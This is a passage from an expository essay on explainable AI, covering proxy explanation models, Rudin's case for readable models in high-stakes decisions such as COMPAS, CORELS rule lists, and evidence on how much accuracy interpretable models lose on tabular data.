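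Explanations that language models write about themselves have a similar effect on confidence, though they are not proxies, since nobody can run them to get an answer. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, asked 28 people to predict GPT-4's answers to altered questions. When they saw GPT-4's explanation of its original answer, their accuracy rose only from 61.4 to 63.4 per cent, but their confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5.

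Studies with people are slow and expensive, so some researchers use language models as participants. Hong and Roth's results suggest caution. Explanations improved the average accuracy of their two language-model judges by about 15 and 31 points, compared with 2 points for people. On the questions that people also answered, judge and human predictions matched only about 60 per cent of the time. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that simulated participants can bypass the explanations altogether.

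Being able to predict a model's output also doesn't guarantee better decisions with its help. According to *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025), people working with an AI did better than the AI alone, but explanations didn't improve their results significantly more than showing them the AI's confidence scores.

### Rudin's argument against proxies

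Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that courts, hospitals and lenders should not rely on a black box with a second model to explain it. The argument has four steps:

1. If a proxy were completely faithful to the network, nobody would need the network.
2. Any other proxy is wrong about some inputs.
3. People can't know for certain which explanations are wrong, so they can't know when to trust them.
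4. High-stakes decisions should therefore use models that people can read directly, which usually lose little or no accuracy.

The first step holds for a readable global proxy that takes the same inputs as the network. If a bank made its decisions with such a proxy, the proxy's rules would be the real reasons for them, even if the network had worked differently inside. But a local proxy such as LIME's can't replace the network, and exact copies such as Preto and Finger's can be as hard to read as the network.

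Rudin says that an explanation model that is correct 90 per cent of the time is wrong the other 10 per cent. Even when its output matches the network's, it may give the wrong reasons for that output.

Rudin's example is COMPAS, a program that US courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores and found that the model depended on race, even after allowing for age and criminal history. Rudin replies that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear and may not use race at all. Age and criminal history correlate with race in the data, so a proxy could use race to imitate a program that uses only those two. The proxy was therefore poor evidence of what COMPAS took into account. COMPAS may still discriminate, since a program can disadvantage a group without using race directly, as the one at St George's did.

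The third step is too strong if it concerns only outputs, because a bank can run the proxy and the network on every applicant and withhold the explanation whenever they disagree. However, a rejected applicant usually can't run either model, and the bank's check covers only outputs. Experiments with people support Rudin on this point. In the study by Baer and colleagues, how well people thought they understood the AI was related to their success in predicting it only when the heat maps were fully correct.

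How much an occasional error matters depends on who uses the explanation. Rudin describes a network for reading X-rays that had learned to use the word "portable", which was printed on some images and indicated the type of equipment. Rudin accepts that even a separate explanation model would have exposed this fault. A developer looking for faults can test each suspicion on the network, so a wrong one wastes only some time, but a judge who relies on a false explanation might keep someone in jail.

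Some of Rudin's other objections concern complexity rather than fidelity. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, which people enter by hand. If they mistype 1 per cent of entries at random, about 73 per cent of forms will contain at least one error. COMPAS also leaves out the seriousness of the current crime, and a judge who can't see inside the program may not realise this.

### How much accuracy do readable models lose?

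Rudin makes the claim about accuracy mainly for structured data with meaningful features, such as tables of ages, debts and test results. On records from Broward County in Florida, a list of three rules was about as accurate as COMPAS. It predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. An algorithm called CORELS found this list by minimising

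$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf 1\{f(x_i)\neq y_i\}+\lambda\times\text{size}(f)$$

where *f* is a list of rules and size(*f*) is the number of rules in it. The first term is the share of training cases that the list gets wrong. If *λ* is 0.01, CORELS adds a rule only if this reduces the error by at least one percentage point. It also proves that no other list has a lower total.

COMPAS is a weak test of the claim, though, because it isn't a neural network. Experts designed it, and Rudin says it would be readable if the company published it. The comparison shows that courts may not need a secret program, but it doesn't show that three rules can match a deep network. Rudin has better evidence from two other projects. In a 2018 credit-scoring competition, readable models did as well as black boxes. In a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the accuracy of different algorithms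 varied by at most 1 per cent.

Newer results support the claim for many tabular datasets, but not all. *XNNTab* (2025) compares models on seven datasets by F1 score, averaged over the classes. On six of them, the better of a logistic regression and a decision tree came within 0.03 of an ordinary neural network. On the seventh, the tree scored 0.45 and the network 0.63. The choice between these two readable models also mattered a lot. On one dataset, the tree scored 0.93 and the logistic regression 0.36.

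A neural network is often not the strongest black box for this kind of data. XGBoost, which adds up the outputs of many trees, beat the ordinary network on six of the seven datasets. On one dataset, it beat the better of the readable models by 0.10, while the network beat that model by less than 0.03. Comparing readable models only with neural networks may therefore underestimate how much performance is lost by using them.

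The loss in accuracy depends partly on how the features interact. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) discusses generalised additive models, which fit a separate curve for each feature and add up the results. They perform comparably to neural networks on tabular data, especially small datasets, but do worse when the answer depends on combinations of many features. *Beyond Black-Box Predictions* (2025) reports that versions using a small neural network for each curve often perform worse than XGBoost and transformers.

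Readable models can also take more work to build. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) tested 16 readable methods on 216 datasets and found that those designed to keep the model small took significantly longer to train. Rudin accepts the extra work, arguing that a flawed model would be worse when the stakes are high.

Rudin also offers a theoretical reason to expect that accurate, readable models exist. When data is limited, many different models are often almost equally accurate, and if this set of models is large and varied, it probably includes a simple one. This is a conjecture and doesn't guarantee such a model for a particular dataset.

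For images, Rudin's main example is a network that compares parts of a picture with parts of its training pictures, such as the head or throat of a certain species of sparrow. It was about as accurate as the ordinary networks it was based on. Its answer is calculated from these comparisons, so they are not a separate explanation. But a deep network still determines which parts count as similar, so only the last step is readable. Rudin gives no example for open-ended text, and nobody has built a readable model that writes as well as a large language model.

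People may not understand a model even if it is a decision tree or a linear model. Lipton points out in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that a deep tree or a long list of rules can be harder to follow than a compact neural network. Weights can also mislead. For example, the weight linking vaccination to flu risk may be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes old age and weak immunity. Participants in Bin Rawshan and colleagues' study made mistakes even with a very small tree in front of them.

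Rudin proposes banning black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate readable model exists. A weaker rule would only make organisations report how accurate readable models are on the same task. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) says the stricter rule would require organisations to prove that no equally accurate readable model exists, and predicts that this would rule out nearly all black boxes for these decisions. Such a proof would be very hard to produce. CORELS can prove that no better list of rules exists for its training data, but not that every other kind of readable model would be less accurate than the black box. The weaker rule seems more practical, and it would still reveal cases where a black box is no more accurate.

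### Learning from models that are partly wrong

Scientists often learn from models they know to be false in places. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter, 2019) compares proxies to such models. Newtonian physics, for example, is good enough for most engineering, although it breaks down at very large and very small scales. On this view, a proxy that is wrong in places can still be useful, as long as its users know where it is reliable.

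Mittelstadt and colleagues borrow the philosopher Mary Hesse's division of a model's properties into three groups: those known to match the real thing, those known not to match, and those for which nobody knows. For a loan proxy, the first group might include its answers for the kinds of applicants the bank has tested it on, and the second might include its lack of hidden layers. Whether the proxy relies on the same features as the network is often unknown, and people go wrong when they treat it as a known match.

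Physicists can calculate how wrong Newton's formulas are, but researchers can rarely do the same for a proxy. At 1 per cent of the speed of light, Newton's formula for momentum is off by about 0.005 per cent, while at 90 per cent it gives less than half the true value. Researchers usually have to find a proxy's limits by testing, and a proxy that does well on familiar inputs can fail on new ones. Mittelstadt and colleagues say that researchers generally avoid this work.

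They therefore defend proxies mainly for experts who know where the approximation fails, and for technicians who use it only within tested limits. These users can ask what would happen if an input changed. For people affected by a decision, they recommend explanations that answer a specific question, such as what an applicant could change to get a loan, and that make the decision easier to contest. Rudin doubts that this is enough for high-stakes decisions. A lender might tell an applicant that they needed $1,000 less debt, but the smallest useful change may differ from person to person, and the black box can't account for circumstances outside its data.

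Gilpin and colleagues consider it unethical to use a simplified description of a system to win people's trust if users can't understand the description's limitations, and worse if it is designed to hide undesirable features of the system. Developers can produce a harmless-looking explanation of a harmful system.

This is compatible with the defence by Mittelstadt and colleagues, because both require the user to know the proxy's limits. The same tree could be a legitimate tool for a bank's engineers but misleading in a letter to a rejected applicant. Adding a fidelity score to the letter might not help much, since many people would not know what the score left out.

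Gilpin and colleagues also repeat a warning that researchers who rely on people's opinions of explanations may build persuasive systems instead of transparent ones. This concern is realistic, since Hong and Roth's participants became much more confident but hardly improved. Simulation tests reduce the risk because they score people's predictions rather than their satisfaction. The law may not require such tests. Rudin notes that European data protection rules leave it unclear whether an explanation of an automated decision has to be accurate, complete or faithful to the model.
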